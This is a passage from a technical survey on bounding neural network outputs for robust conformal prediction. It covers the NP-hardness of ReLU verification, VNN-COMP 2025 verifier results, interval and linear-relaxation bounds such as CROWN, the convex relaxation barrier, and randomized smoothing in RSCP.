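The search ends because there are finitely many neurons to split, and the network is linear on any region with no undecided neurons. With k undecided neurons, the search usually needs far fewer than 2ᵏ regions, because fixing one neuron shrinks the region, which often decides others, and the easily computed bound eliminates many regions long before every neuron is fixed.

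If the user only needs to know whether the output stays below some limit, the search can stop even earlier. Suppose we want to prove f(x) ≤ 1.5 in the example. Bounding the two terms separately gives only f(x) ≤ 2, which is not enough. After one split, the bound is 1 on both halves, which completes the proof.

Verifiers differ in what they split, and for networks with few inputs it can be better to split the input region into smaller boxes. Some verifiers also record combinations of choices that led to a contradiction so that they don't try them again, a technique borrowed from solvers for logical formulas.

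A search that runs out of time still gives a sound lower bound on the whole ball. This is the lowest of the bounds on the remaining regions, or the lowest value found so far if that is smaller. The coverage proofs for robust conformal prediction hold for any sound bound, so the defender can stop the search at any moment, but a looser bound makes the prediction sets larger.

### Why no fast algorithm is likely to exist

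Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The problem is to decide, given a network and a list of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, whether some input satisfies them all. It is in NP because anyone can check a proposed input quickly by running the network on it. It is complete for NP because a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. A fast algorithm here is one that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time is bounded by a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. Most computer scientists believe that no such algorithm exists, an assumption written as P ≠ NP.

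The proof translates 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. The translation uses one input between 0 and 1 for each variable, where 1 means true, and replaces "not x" with 1 − x. For a clause whose three terms have the values q₁, q₂ and q₃, the network computes

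y = 1 − ReLU(1 − q₁ − q₂ − q₃).

This equals 1 if at least one term is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output neuron adds the y's, so a formula with n clauses is satisfiable exactly when some input of zeros and ones gives an output of n.

The proof must also exclude inputs strictly between 0 and 1, because setting every input to 0.5 would give y = 1 for every clause, whether or not the formula is satisfiable. For each input x, Katz and colleagues add a small circuit that computes ReLU(ε′ − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε′) for some tiny ε′, and require the result to lie between 0 and ε′. As printed, this condition excludes nothing; even x = 0.5 gives 0, which is allowed. The theorem still holds if the result is required to equal ε′, because only x = 0 and x = 1 give that value.

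A more recent construction is closer to the problem in conformal prediction, because it involves only a maximum over a box, with no side conditions on the outputs. Soltanalian (2026), in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, encodes each clause with four neurons in a single hidden layer. Three of them compute ReLU(q − 1/2), one for each term, and have output weight 2/3. The fourth computes ReLU((q₁ + q₂ + q₃)/3 − 1/3) and has output weight −1. If t ≥ 1 of the three terms are true, the first three neurons contribute t/3 in total and the fourth subtracts (t − 1)/3, which leaves 1/3 for any such t. If t = 0, all four contribute 0.

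Rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum over the whole box is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the smallest number of clauses that any assignment leaves false. For example, every assignment of three variables makes exactly one of the eight possible clauses false, so the corresponding network, which has 32 neurons, has a maximum of 7/3 instead of 8/3. The box [0, 1]ᵈ is an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5, so computing the exact maximum over an ℓ∞ ball is NP-hard even for a small network.

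Soltanalian's technical report shows that one natural way of slightly changing the weights of such networks doesn't make them easy. The change adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹, about 0.0005, to every weight and constant. Soltanalian proves that this noise almost never changes the answer for the formulas in question, so a complete verifier that was fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would give fast randomized algorithms for all problems in NP. Soltanalian doesn't claim that trained networks are typically hard.

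### Approximate answers are hard too

Weng and colleagues studied a related quantity, the smallest perturbation r₀ that changes the classifier's decision. A verifier certifies some radius r ≤ r₀, and the ratio r₀/r measures how conservative that radius is. They proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n on every ReLU network with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows. If this asymptotic limit applied at 10,000 neurons, where 0.99 ln n is about 9.1, it would rule out a polynomial-time guarantee of coming within a factor of nine. Under the stronger exponential time hypothesis, which says roughly that 3-SAT takes exponential time in the worst case, they also rule out algorithms that take 2^o(nᶜ) time, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

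Both results are for the ℓ1 norm and limit how well one can approximate a radius, whereas robust conformal prediction fixes the radius and needs a bound on the output. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) shows that approximating the maximum output within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a multiplicative approximation must return exactly zero when the maximum is zero, which makes it at least as hard as telling whether the maximum is zero or slightly positive. For prediction sets, the important quantity is the additive gap between the bound and the true extreme.

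Soltanalian's construction shows that the additive gap can be as large as possible. It relies on a theorem by Håstad, which implies that it is NP-hard to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which no assignment satisfies more than nine tenths of the clauses. With 1,200 clauses, the network's maximum is 400 in the first case and at most 360 in the second. If 380 is subtracted from the output and a sigmoid is applied, the highest probability in the box is almost exactly 1 in the first case and almost exactly 0 in the second. The minimum of the score 1 − f(x)_y is therefore near 0 in the first case and near 1 in the second. An algorithm that always returned a sound lower bound noticeably above 0 in the second case would tell the two kinds of formula apart. So unless P = NP, every polynomial-time method of bounding scores is practically useless on some networks, even if it works well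 on others.

### Few inputs help, unless the network is deep

Many of the 2ᵏ patterns never occur, because no input satisfies all their inequalities at once. Froese and colleagues note that a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (including the output layer) and at most n neurons per hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear regions. If d and ℓ are small, one can check every region. Soltanalian did something similar for networks with three inputs and 32 neurons, where the maximum must lie at a point where three boundaries meet. There are only 8,436 triples of boundaries to check, compared with 4.3 billion on/off patterns.

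This enumeration becomes impractical as d grows, because d is in the exponent. A running time such as 2ᵈ times a fixed power of the network's size would be practical for, say, 20 inputs, but Froese and colleagues give strong evidence that no algorithm of this kind exists, even for networks with one hidden layer. They show that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs. An algorithm of this kind would therefore also yield one for many problems believed not to have any, such as finding k mutually connected points in a graph. With more layers, the problem is hard for higher levels of the W hierarchy. Under the exponential time hypothesis, simple enumeration is essentially optimal. The same paper proves that computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is also hard.

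Depth alone makes the problem hard, since deciding whether the output is ever positive is NP-hard even for single-input networks when the number of layers is unlimited. Composing a simple function with itself shows how depth can create many linear pieces. The function t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2) rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval [0, 1]. Applying it twice gives two peaks, and each further application doubles their number. Thirty layers with two neurons each therefore produce about a billion linear pieces.

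A small colour photograph gives an image classifier 3,072 inputs, which makes the bound on the number of regions too large to show that exact computation is practical. The attacker can change all 3,072 inputs, even if natural photographs occupy only a small part of the input space.

### What verifiers manage in practice

NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm works on every network, but the networks people train may not be among the hard ones. The best evidence on this comes from the annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of seven verifiers. Each instance consists of a network, a property to check and a time limit, and a verifier solves it by proving the property or finding an input that violates it. The time limits within a benchmark may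 total at most six hours, and the verifiers run on a rented machine with at most one graphics card.

The winner was α,β-CROWN, which combines branch and bound with fast bounds computed on a graphics card. Its results on seven of the benchmarks follow.

| Task | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying sentences | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 100% |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% |
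| 3-SAT formulas written as networks | 100 to 35,000 | 2 to 100 | 100 | 100% |
| Detecting malware | 102,000 to 1.5 million | about 4,000 | 150 | 100% |
| Small images, fully connected networks | 575,000 to 1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 180 | 85% |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 466,000 to 7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 99% |
| CIFAR100, residual networks | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 64.5% |

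The time limit was 20 seconds for each sentence, 116 seconds for each aircraft property and 100 seconds for each CIFAR100 image. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex for these aircraft networks. Checking the same properties originally took between seconds and days, and some runs never finished. Three verifiers now solve all 186 instances within the 116-second limit. Verifiers even solved the random 3-SAT formulas, which had up to 100 variables and were encoded much as in the hardness proof.

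The number of parameters predicts difficulty poorly. The networks for indoor objects are among the largest in the table, but the camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre, so probably few neurons are undecided. The CIFAR100 networks are smaller, but α,β-CROWN failed to decide 71 of the 200 instances.

The CIFAR100 figure is misleading in both directions. The α,β-CROWN team, which proposed that benchmark, removed the images on which a simple verifier already succeeds, so the share of all images would be higher. But the team also used that verifier while training the networks, which tends to make them easier to verify than ordinary ones.

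A verifier can also solve a high share of instances mostly by finding counterexamples, which are successful attacks. Of the 153 small-image instances that α,β-CROWN solved, it found counterexamples for 131 and proofs for only 22. A counterexample gives the defender no sound bound, so the relevant count is the number of proofs. Among the instances where it found no counterexample, α,β-CROWN proved 22 of 49 properties on the small images and 100 of 171 on CIFAR100.

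Another verifier, NNV, ranks first in the official CIFAR100 results, with 190 proofs and no counterexamples. But at least 19 of those proofs must be wrong, because α,β-CROWN found valid counterexamples for 29 of the same 200 instances. When the organizers repeated the scoring with a small tolerance for rounding errors, they counted exactly 19 incorrect results for NNV across the regular benchmarks. These errors probably occurred because NNV can fall back, for large networks, on a method based on conformal prediction that gives only probabilistic guarantees. Anyone who used such answers as sound bounds would lose the proof of robust coverage.

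A subtler problem is that rounding can make a bound that is sound in exact arithmetic fail slightly on the hardware that runs the classifier. Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violate a property on one machine but not on another, because the machines round intermediate results differently. This should rarely matter in conformal prediction, since it can change the outcome only when a score lies almost exactly on the threshold.

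None of these networks is large by current standards. The α,β-CROWN team also contributed a benchmark of vision transformers, but shrank the models to two or three layers and about 70,000 parameters because transformers are difficult to verify. These small transformers classify only around 60% of clean CIFAR10 images correctly.

### What conformal prediction adds

For each image, standard robustness verification checks only whether any point in the ball can change the predicted class. Robust conformal prediction is harder in several ways.

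Test-time bounding requires deciding, for each label y, whether the ball contains a point x′ with s(x′, y) ≤ q. For 5,000 test images, that is 50,000 problems if there are 10 labels and 5 million if there are 1,000. If every problem ran to a 100-second limit on one machine, the first set would take 58 days and the second almost 16 years.

Most of these problems don't need a complete verifier, however. A label belongs in the set if its score at the received input is already at most q, or if an attack finds a point in the ball with such a score. A label can be excluded if a quickly computed lower bound on its score over the ball is above q. Only the remaining labels require a search, and if the search runs out of time with its lower bound still at or below q, the defender has to include the label.

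Calibration-time bounding needs only one problem per calibration example, but the threshold depends on the sizes of the maxima. A verifier that returns only yes or no can still locate the threshold by repeated halving, because the threshold is at most t exactly when at least b of the n maxima are at most t. For a score between 0 and 1, one can check t = 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75, and so on. Ten rounds locate the threshold to within 0.001 and take up to ten queries per example. If the verifier returns no answer, the maximum is counted as above t, which can make the threshold too high but not too low.

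The score itself adds further nonlinearity. Classifiers usually turn their raw outputs z₁, z₂, …, called logits, into probabilities with the softmax function, which can be written as

f(x)_y = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(z_j − z_y)), with the sum over all labels j other than y.

The logits are piecewise linear in x, but the probabilities are not. A simple remedy is to bound each logit separately and combine the extremes. This is sound but not exact, because the extremes may occur at different inputs. Suppose two labels have logits z₁ = x and z₂ = x − 1, where x lies between −1 and 1. The difference z₁ − z₂ is always 1, so the first label always has a probability of 0.73. Separate bounds allow any difference from −1 to 3, and so any probability from 0.27 to 0.95.

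An exact method has to work with the softmax directly, which can make calibration-time bounding harder than test-time bounding. Within one linear region, the sum of exponentials is a convex function of the input. Test-time bounding needs the lowest score, which means the highest probability and the smallest sum, and minimizing a convex function is easy. Calibration-time bounding needs the highest score and so the largest sum. Maximizing a convex function is hard in general, because every corner of the region may be a separate local maximum. With more than two labels, the calibration-time problem can therefore remain hard even after a complete method has fixed the state of every neuron.

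The exact minimum or maximum is even harder to compute for the APS score, because the score sums the probabilities of the labels ranked above y, and those labels can change within the ball. Suppose y has a probability of 0.34 and one other label has 0.35. With u fixed at 1, the score of y is 0.69. If a tiny perturbation swaps the two probabilities, the other label drops out of the sum and the score falls to 0.35. An exact method therefore needs another yes-or-no variable for each of the other labels, to record whether it ranks above y. With 1,000 labels, this adds 999 variables to those for the neurons.

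For their image classifiers, Jeary and colleagues used only incomplete verifiers, which give sound but not exact bounds. They write that complete methods would be computationally infeasible for large networks.

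## Cheaper bounds on network outputs and how loose they become

An incomplete verifier avoids the search over on/off patterns. It encloses the possible outputs of one layer in a simple shape, such as a box, and uses that shape to compute another that encloses the possible outputs of the next layer. The last shape gives sound bounds on the network's output, and the computation takes polynomial time. The bounds are loose because each shape also contains values that no input in the ball produces, and the shapes for later layers must also enclose the outputs computed from those values.

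### Interval bound propagation

The cheapest shape is a box, which needs only a lowest and a highest value for each neuron. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, describe each interval by its midpoint μ and radius r. A linear layer with weights W and constants b turns these into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

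where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. ReLU never decreases, so one applies it to both ends of the interval. For an ℓ∞ ball, the first midpoint is x and every radius is ε. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

For an ℓ2 ball, a box of the same radius is far too large. On CIFAR images, the box around an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.125 has corners 6.9 from its center. Treating the first layer separately gives a tighter bound, in which a neuron with weights w has radius ε‖w‖₂.

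Interval bounds are loose for the network from the previous section, f(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1]. The first neuron's input lies between 0 and 2, and the second's between −1 and 1. After ReLU, the intervals are [0, 2] and [0, 1], so the bounds on their difference are 0 − 1 = −1 and 2 − 0 = 2. The exact range is [0, 1]. To reach −1, x would have to be −1 in the first neuron and 1 in the second. The intervals allow this impossible combination because they don't record how the two neurons vary together.

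This loss is easy to reduce in the last layer. The softmax depends only on differences between logits, and each difference is a linear function of the last hidden layer. Gowal and colleagues therefore subtract the two logits' rows of weights first and bound the difference directly.

### Enclosing each neuron between two lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of how neurons depend on x by bounding them with linear functions instead of constants. The best-known version is CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*. Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. Only an undecided neuron, with l < 0 < u, needs an approximation, and for this CROWN uses

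a·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for some slope a between 0 and 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU graph, and the lower line passes through the origin. To find an upper bound on an output, CROWN works backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each of these with its upper line if its weight is positive, and with its lower line if its weight is negative.
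3. Substitute the linear formula for that layer's inputs, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs plus a constant.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only a linear function w·x + c of the network's input remains. Its maximum over an ℓ∞ ball is w·x + c + ε‖w‖₁, evaluated at the centre.

To get a lower bound, CROWN uses the opposite lines in step 2. Each neuron's lines depend on its l and u, so CROWN first computes these by running the same procedure on each hidden layer in turn, treating that layer's neurons as outputs.

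In the example, the first neuron is always on and equals x + 1. The second has l = −1 and u = 1, so its lines are ax and (x + 1)/2. Since it has a negative weight, the upper bound on f uses the lower line:

f(x) ≤ x + 1 − ax = 1 + (1 − a)x ≤ 2 − a,

f(x) ≥ x + 1 − (x + 1)/2 = (x + 1)/2 ≥ 0.

With slope 0, the bounds are [0, 2]. With slope 1, they are the exact range [0, 1].

Fast-Lin, an earlier method by Weng and colleagues, makes the two lines parallel. Here both have a slope of 1/2, and the bounds are [0, 1.5]. CROWN instead sets a = 1 if u ≥ |l| and a = 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the lower line and the ReLU graph. On fully connected networks with four and seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues certified radii that were 19% to 26% larger on average with CROWN than with Fast-Lin. But on the seven-layer CIFAR10 network, the average ℓ∞ radius was only 0.0017,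 less than half a brightness step. CROWN also handles smooth functions such as tanh and the sigmoid, with tangents and chords as the two lines.

### Tuning the slopes

The lower line with the smallest area does not always give the best bound, because the best line depends on what later layers do with the neuron's output. On [−1, 1], CROWN's rule happens to give the right slope. On the shorter interval [−1, 0.8], u is smaller than |l|, so the rule gives slope 0 and an upper bound of 1.8. Slope 1 gives an upper bound of 1, which is still the exact maximum.

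Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, developed the method now called α-CROWN, which treats the slopes as parameters to optimize. (The α in the name stands for the slopes, written a here because α is already the error rate.) Every choice of slopes between 0 and 1 gives a sound bound, so one can look for the best:

lower bound = the maximum over slopes of the minimum over the ball of the lower linear function.

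For the upper bound, the maximum and minimum swap places. The inner problem has the closed form given in step 4. α-CROWN solves the outer problem approximately by gradient steps, moving any slope that leaves the range from 0 to 1 back into it. In the example, the upper bound 2 − a falls as a rises, so the steps push a up to 1. The bound is sound at every step, so one can stop at any point. The lower-bound formula printed in Xu and colleagues' paper takes the minimum over slopes, which would select the loosest bound. *Neural Network Certification Informed Power System Transient Stability Preventive Control* (2024), which applies the method to electricity grids, gives the correct formula.

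Changing the slopes in early layers also changes l and u in later ones. When the interval [l, u] narrows, the two lines move closer together, and some neurons are no longer undecided.

### Why the bounds loosen with depth, width and radius

Intervals can widen quickly with depth. Suppose every layer has n neurons, each weight is 1/√n or −1/√n at random, and all neurons are on throughout the ball, so that the network is linear there. Moving every input by up to ε can move a first-layer neuron by √n·ε. The rule r′ = |W| r multiplies the radius by √n at every later layer, so by the third layer it is n^1.5·ε, or 1,000ε for n = 100. A third-layer neuron can actually move by only about 8ε, because the random signs make most of the changes cancel. Linear relaxation is exact here, since it multiplies the layers' weights together before taking absolute values.

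Linear relaxation loses accuracy at undecided neurons. The upper line is furthest above the ReLU graph at z = 0, where the gap is u|l|/(u + |l|). If z ranges from −ρ to ρ, this gap is ρ/2. A larger perturbation radius therefore widens the gap at undecided neurons and makes more neurons undecided. Wider layers have more of these gaps to add up. The gaps also grow with depth, because loose bounds on one layer give the next layer wider intervals.

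### The convex relaxation barrier

CROWN uses one lower line per neuron, but both 0 and z are valid lower bounds on ReLU(z). Together with the upper line, they form a triangle, the tightest convex enclosure of a single undecided ReLU. A linear program can use all three sides at once. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* that a large family of verifiers can't give a tighter bound than the linear program with a triangle for every undecided neuron, where l and u also come from such programs. The family includes interval propagation, Fast-Lin and CROWN.

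The limit can be well short of the exact answer. Take

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1.

The exact maximum is 2. Both neurons have l = −2 and u = 2, so their upper lines are (x₁ + x₂ + 2)/2 and (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/2. These sum to x₁ + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3. Tuning the slopes doesn't change this bound, because both weights are positive and the upper bound uses only upper lines.

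Salman and colleagues measured how much the limit matters by solving the linear programs for every neuron, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster of 1,000 machines. In one experiment, they bounded the share of MNIST test images of handwritten digits that an ℓ∞ attacker could make a network misclassify. The network in the table has two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver had an hour per problem and didn't always finish, so the true share lies between the values in the third and fourth columns.

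| Training | ε | Proven attackable | Upper limit, exact solver | Upper limit, triangles | Upper limit, greedy lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 10.16% | 13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.43% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 16.25% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| With bounds in the loss | 0.1 | 14.45% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first row, replacing the fast greedy method with the best possible triangles removes only 35% to 40% of the excess over the true share. In the last row, both methods are close to the true share.

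A second experiment compared certified radii with the smallest perturbations an attack could find, using ten images each from MNIST and CIFAR10. The certified radii were 1.5 to 5 times smaller for the MNIST networks with ordinary or adversarial training, and 1.5 to 2 times smaller for the CIFAR10 networks. Part of this difference may be because the attack missed smaller perturbations.

These measurements are from 2019 and involve small networks, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. The theorem still holds, and it applies to α-CROWN. Xu and colleagues showed that tuned slopes can give tighter bounds than a linear program whose l and u come from a cheaper method, but they cannot give tighter bounds than one that has the best l and u for every neuron.

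### Ways past the barrier

The barrier applies to methods that enclose each ReLU using only the range of its own input z. Considering the variables that make up z can give tighter bounds. In the last example, x₁ is at most 1, so ReLU(x₁ + x₂) ≤ 1 + x₂ and ReLU(x₁ − x₂) ≤ 1 − x₂. Adding the two gives the exact maximum of 2. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) presents two verifiers based on such inequalities. In its experiments, the faster one outperformed the strongest possible method to which the barrier applies.

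Other methods enclose several neurons jointly. Here, the two ReLU outputs together never exceed x₁ + 1, but neither neuron's triangle implies this. Semidefinite programming, a kind of convex optimization that takes more computation, can also represent interactions within a layer. Salman and colleagues note that the resulting bounds are sometimes tighter than those from the triangles and sometimes looser.

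Branch and bound is the third way, since splitting an undecided neuron removes its gap. Xu and colleagues used α-CROWN to bound hundreds of regions at once on a graphics card. On the deepest of their three CIFAR10 networks, the average time per problem was 82 seconds, and 1.6% of problems ran past the one-hour limit. An older search that solved a linear program for each region averaged 2,855 seconds and ran out of time on 54%. The faster search made up for its looser bounds by examining about four times as many regions in less time. It still has to solve an occasional linear program, because α-CROWN doesn't use the inequalities that define a region and so can't detect when a region contains no inputs.

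These timings date from 2020, but the approach is still in use. α,β-CROWN belongs to the same line of work, and *Certified but Private* (2026) combines plain CROWN with zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic proofs that reveal only that a statement is true.

### Training networks to have tight bounds

The looseness depends on the weights, so training can reduce it. Gowal and colleagues average the ordinary loss with a second loss computed from the worst logits that the intervals allow, with the true label at its lower bound and every other label at its upper bound. Gradient descent on the second loss favours weights that keep the intervals narrow. They start training at ε = 0 and increase ε slowly, because otherwise the bounds would at first be too wide for the network to learn much.

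After such training, interval bounds alone proved that an attacker with ε = 8/255 could cause errors on at most 68.44% of CIFAR10 images. A mixed-integer solver lowered this only to 67.96%. At ε = 2/255, intervals gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%. Interval bounds can therefore be nearly as tight as those from a method that needs far more computation, but only on networks trained for interval bounds.

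Training with interval bounds lowers accuracy on clean images. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, a network with ordinary training misclassified 48.84% of clean images, and one trained with interval bounds misclassified 84.04%. But for the second network, Gowal and colleagues could prove that at most 93.87% of images would be misclassified under attack at ε = 1/255. This was an early attempt, in 2018, so current training methods may lose less accuracy. Verifier-based training is still in use, as with the CIFAR100 networks in the 2025 competition.

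For conformal prediction, the loss of accuracy matters as much as the tighter bounds. A network that misclassifies 84% of clean images needs many labels per set to reach 90% coverage, even without an attack. If ε is small, an ordinary network may give smaller sets despite its looser bounds.

Training also can't make interval bounds tight for every purpose. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, proved that for any network that classifies three points, there is some true statement about its behaviour around these points that intervals cannot prove. They also showed that for any radius below 1, there is a finite set of points, at least 2 apart, for which intervals cannot prove any network with one hidden layer robust at that radius. The balls around these points don't overlap, so the difficulty comes from the intervals and not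 from the classification task.

### Time and memory

Zhang and colleagues report that the amount of computation CROWN needs is proportional to m²n³ for a fully connected network with m layers of n neurons. Bounding one neuron means going back through up to m layers at n² multiplications each, and there are mn neurons to bound. Doubling the depth therefore quadruples the computation, and doubling the width multiplies it by eight. In 2018, on a single processor core, CROWN took about 17 seconds per CIFAR10 image for seven layers of 1,024 neurons and 49 seconds for six layers of 2,048. These times probably include a search for the largest certifiable radius, which conformal prediction doesn't need because ε is fixed.

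In a convolutional network, each neuron has few connections, so the amount of computation grows roughly with the square of the number of neurons. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025) say in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* that this quadratic growth makes verifiers hard to use on large models. They add that incomplete verifiers give loose bounds even on small and medium models, though their paper proposes a competing method.

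Memory can become the limit before computing time does. The largest CIFAR10 network that Gowal and colleagues trained has about 230,000 neurons, with 65,536 in each of the first two layers. Intervals need two numbers per neuron, which take less than 2 megabytes. CROWN needs a coefficient for each pair of neurons across the two layers it relates. For the first two layers, a full table would have 4.3 billion entries and take 17 gigabytes. For two layers of 64 channels at 112 × 112 pixels, a common size in networks for full-resolution ImageNet pictures, the table would take 2.6 terabytes. Many of the entries are zero, since convolutions connect only nearby neurons, and a program can process the table in batches. Both reduce the memory needed, but the nonzero entries still take time to compute. α-CROWN repeats the calculation at every gradient step, and Xu and colleagues show a run of 200 steps.

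Software can also derive linear bounds for transformers automatically. But attention layers multiply quantities that both depend on the input and then apply a softmax, which loosens the bounds even when every ReLU's input has a fixed sign across the perturbation ball. This helps explain why the α,β-CROWN team had to shrink its vision transformers.

### From loose bounds to larger prediction sets

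For the score 1 − f(x)_y, Jeary and colleagues turn a verifier's upper bound on the probability of y into a lower bound on the score by subtracting it from 1. In test-time bounding, a wrong label stays out as long as this lower bound L is above the threshold q. Suppose that exact bounds would exclude the label, so that s_min > q. It then enters the set exactly when

s_min − L ≥ s_min − q,

which means that the error in the bound is at least as large as the gap between the label's lowest score and the threshold.

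Suppose the example network gives a wrong label the probability sigmoid(f(x) − 2), where f(x) = ReLU(x+1) − ReLU(x) and x lies between −1 and 1.

| Method | Bounds on f | Lower bound on the score | Upper bound on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | [−1, 2] | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Lines, slope 0 | [0, 2] | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| Lines, slope 1 (exact) | [0, 1] | 0.73 | 0.88 |

If q = 0.6, the gap is 0.13. The interval bound and the slope-0 bound are each off by 0.23, which is more than the gap, so the label enters the set with either one but stays out with the slope-1 bound.

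Calibration-time bounding uses the last column, which covers the true labels of calibration examples. In that column, slope 0 does as well as slope 1, and only the interval bounds are loose. A method can therefore be tight enough for one version and too loose for the other, even on the same network.

Set sizes do not always grow gradually as the bounds loosen. Suppose a classifier gives one of ten labels a logit of 6 and the others 0, and q = 0.85, so that a label needs a probability of at least 0.15. To isolate the effect of looseness, suppose also that the attacker can barely change the logits, but that the verifier's bounds on each one are off by g in both directions. The highest probability that these bounds allow for a wrong label is then

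1 / (1 + 411·e^(−2g)).

At g = 2.1 this is 0.14, and the set contains one label. At g = 2.2 it is 0.17, so all nine wrong labels enter the set together and make it trivial.

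## Bounding noise-averaged scores, 2021 to early 2024

Gendler and colleagues replaced the user's score with its average over random noise added to the input, rather than using a verifier to bound the original score. In their method, randomly smoothed conformal prediction (RSCP), the averaged score changes slowly with the input whatever the network computes, so nobody has to search the ball for a minimum or maximum. But the average is over infinitely many noise vectors, so in practice it has to be estimated from samples. Yan and colleagues pointed out that RSCP's guarantee does not account for the sampling error. When they corrected for it, every prediction set became trivial until they also changed the score.

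### The smoothed score

Averaging a function over random noise added to its input is called randomized smoothing. RSCP starts from any nonconformity score s with values between 0 and 1, such as 1 − f(x)_y or APS, and forms

s̄(x, y) = the average of s(x + δ, y) over Gaussian noise δ,

where every coordinate of δ is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. It then applies Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most t, so Φ⁻¹ stretches the interval from 0 to 1 over the whole number line. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. If x̃ lies within ℓ2 distance ε of x, then

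Φ⁻¹(s̄(x̃, y)) ≤ Φ⁻¹(s̄(x, y)) + ε/σ.

The defender calibrates on the transformed averages and adds ε/σ to the threshold. On the original scale, the size of this shift depends on the average. With ε/σ = 0.5, an average of 0.5 can rise to at most 0.69, and an average of 0.95 to at most 0.98.

### Where ε/σ comes from

Gendler and colleagues took this bound from a lemma in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), but it also follows from a short argument. Let x̃ be a point at distance ε from x, and let p = s̄(x, y). The score is one of the functions with values between 0 and 1 whose average over noise around x is p, so its average around x̃ can't exceed the highest average that any of these functions has there.

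By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the average around x̃ is highest when h equals 1 where noise around x̃ is most likely to land relative to noise around x, and 0 everywhere else. For Gaussian noise, the ratio of the two densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction from x to x̃, and it grows with that distance. The worst h is therefore a step function that equals 0 on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to that direction and 1 on the other.

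Let t be the position along that direction, measured from x, and let c be the position of the boundary. Noise around x gives t a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ, so the average of h is p when c = −σΦ⁻¹(p). Noise around x̃ gives t a mean of ε, and the average of h becomes

P(t > c) = Φ((ε − c)/σ) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + ε/σ).

Applying Φ⁻¹ gives the bound. Points closer to x allow a smaller shift, so the bound holds throughout the ball.

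This argument doesn't depend on the network's weights, depth or activation functions. The defender only needs to run the network on noisy inputs, so the model's parameters could be secret. The drawback is that the bound must hold for even the worst function with the same average. Zargarbashi and colleagues later tightened it by using more information about the scores than their average.

### What RSCP achieved

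Gendler and colleagues tested RSCP at the radii where ordinary conformal prediction had failed, 0.125 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on ImageNet. They set σ = 2ε, so the threshold rose by 0.5 on the transformed scale. They used 256 noisy copies of each CIFAR image but only 64 of each ImageNet image because GPU memory was limited. They generated the attacks with SmoothAdv, a version of projected gradient descent designed for smoothed classifiers.

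With smoothed HPS scores and the ordinary threshold, coverage under attack was 86.78% on CIFAR10, 87.10% on CIFAR100 and 88.12% on ImageNet. Without smoothing, it was between 27% and 38%. Raising the threshold by ε/σ brought coverage above 90% on all three datasets, so most of the measured gain came from smoothing and from networks trained on noisy images. Gendler and colleagues also derived a lower bound on the coverage of sets that keep the ordinary threshold, but Massena and colleagues later found a mistake in the proof.

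The running time depends on how many noisy copies fit on the graphics card at once. On a GTX 1080 Ti, a CIFAR10 prediction with 256 copies took 0.031 seconds when all the copies went through the network together and 4.9 seconds when they went through one at a time. Ordinary conformal prediction took 0.019 seconds. An ImageNet prediction with 64 copies took 0.44 seconds, compared with 0.10 for ordinary conformal prediction.

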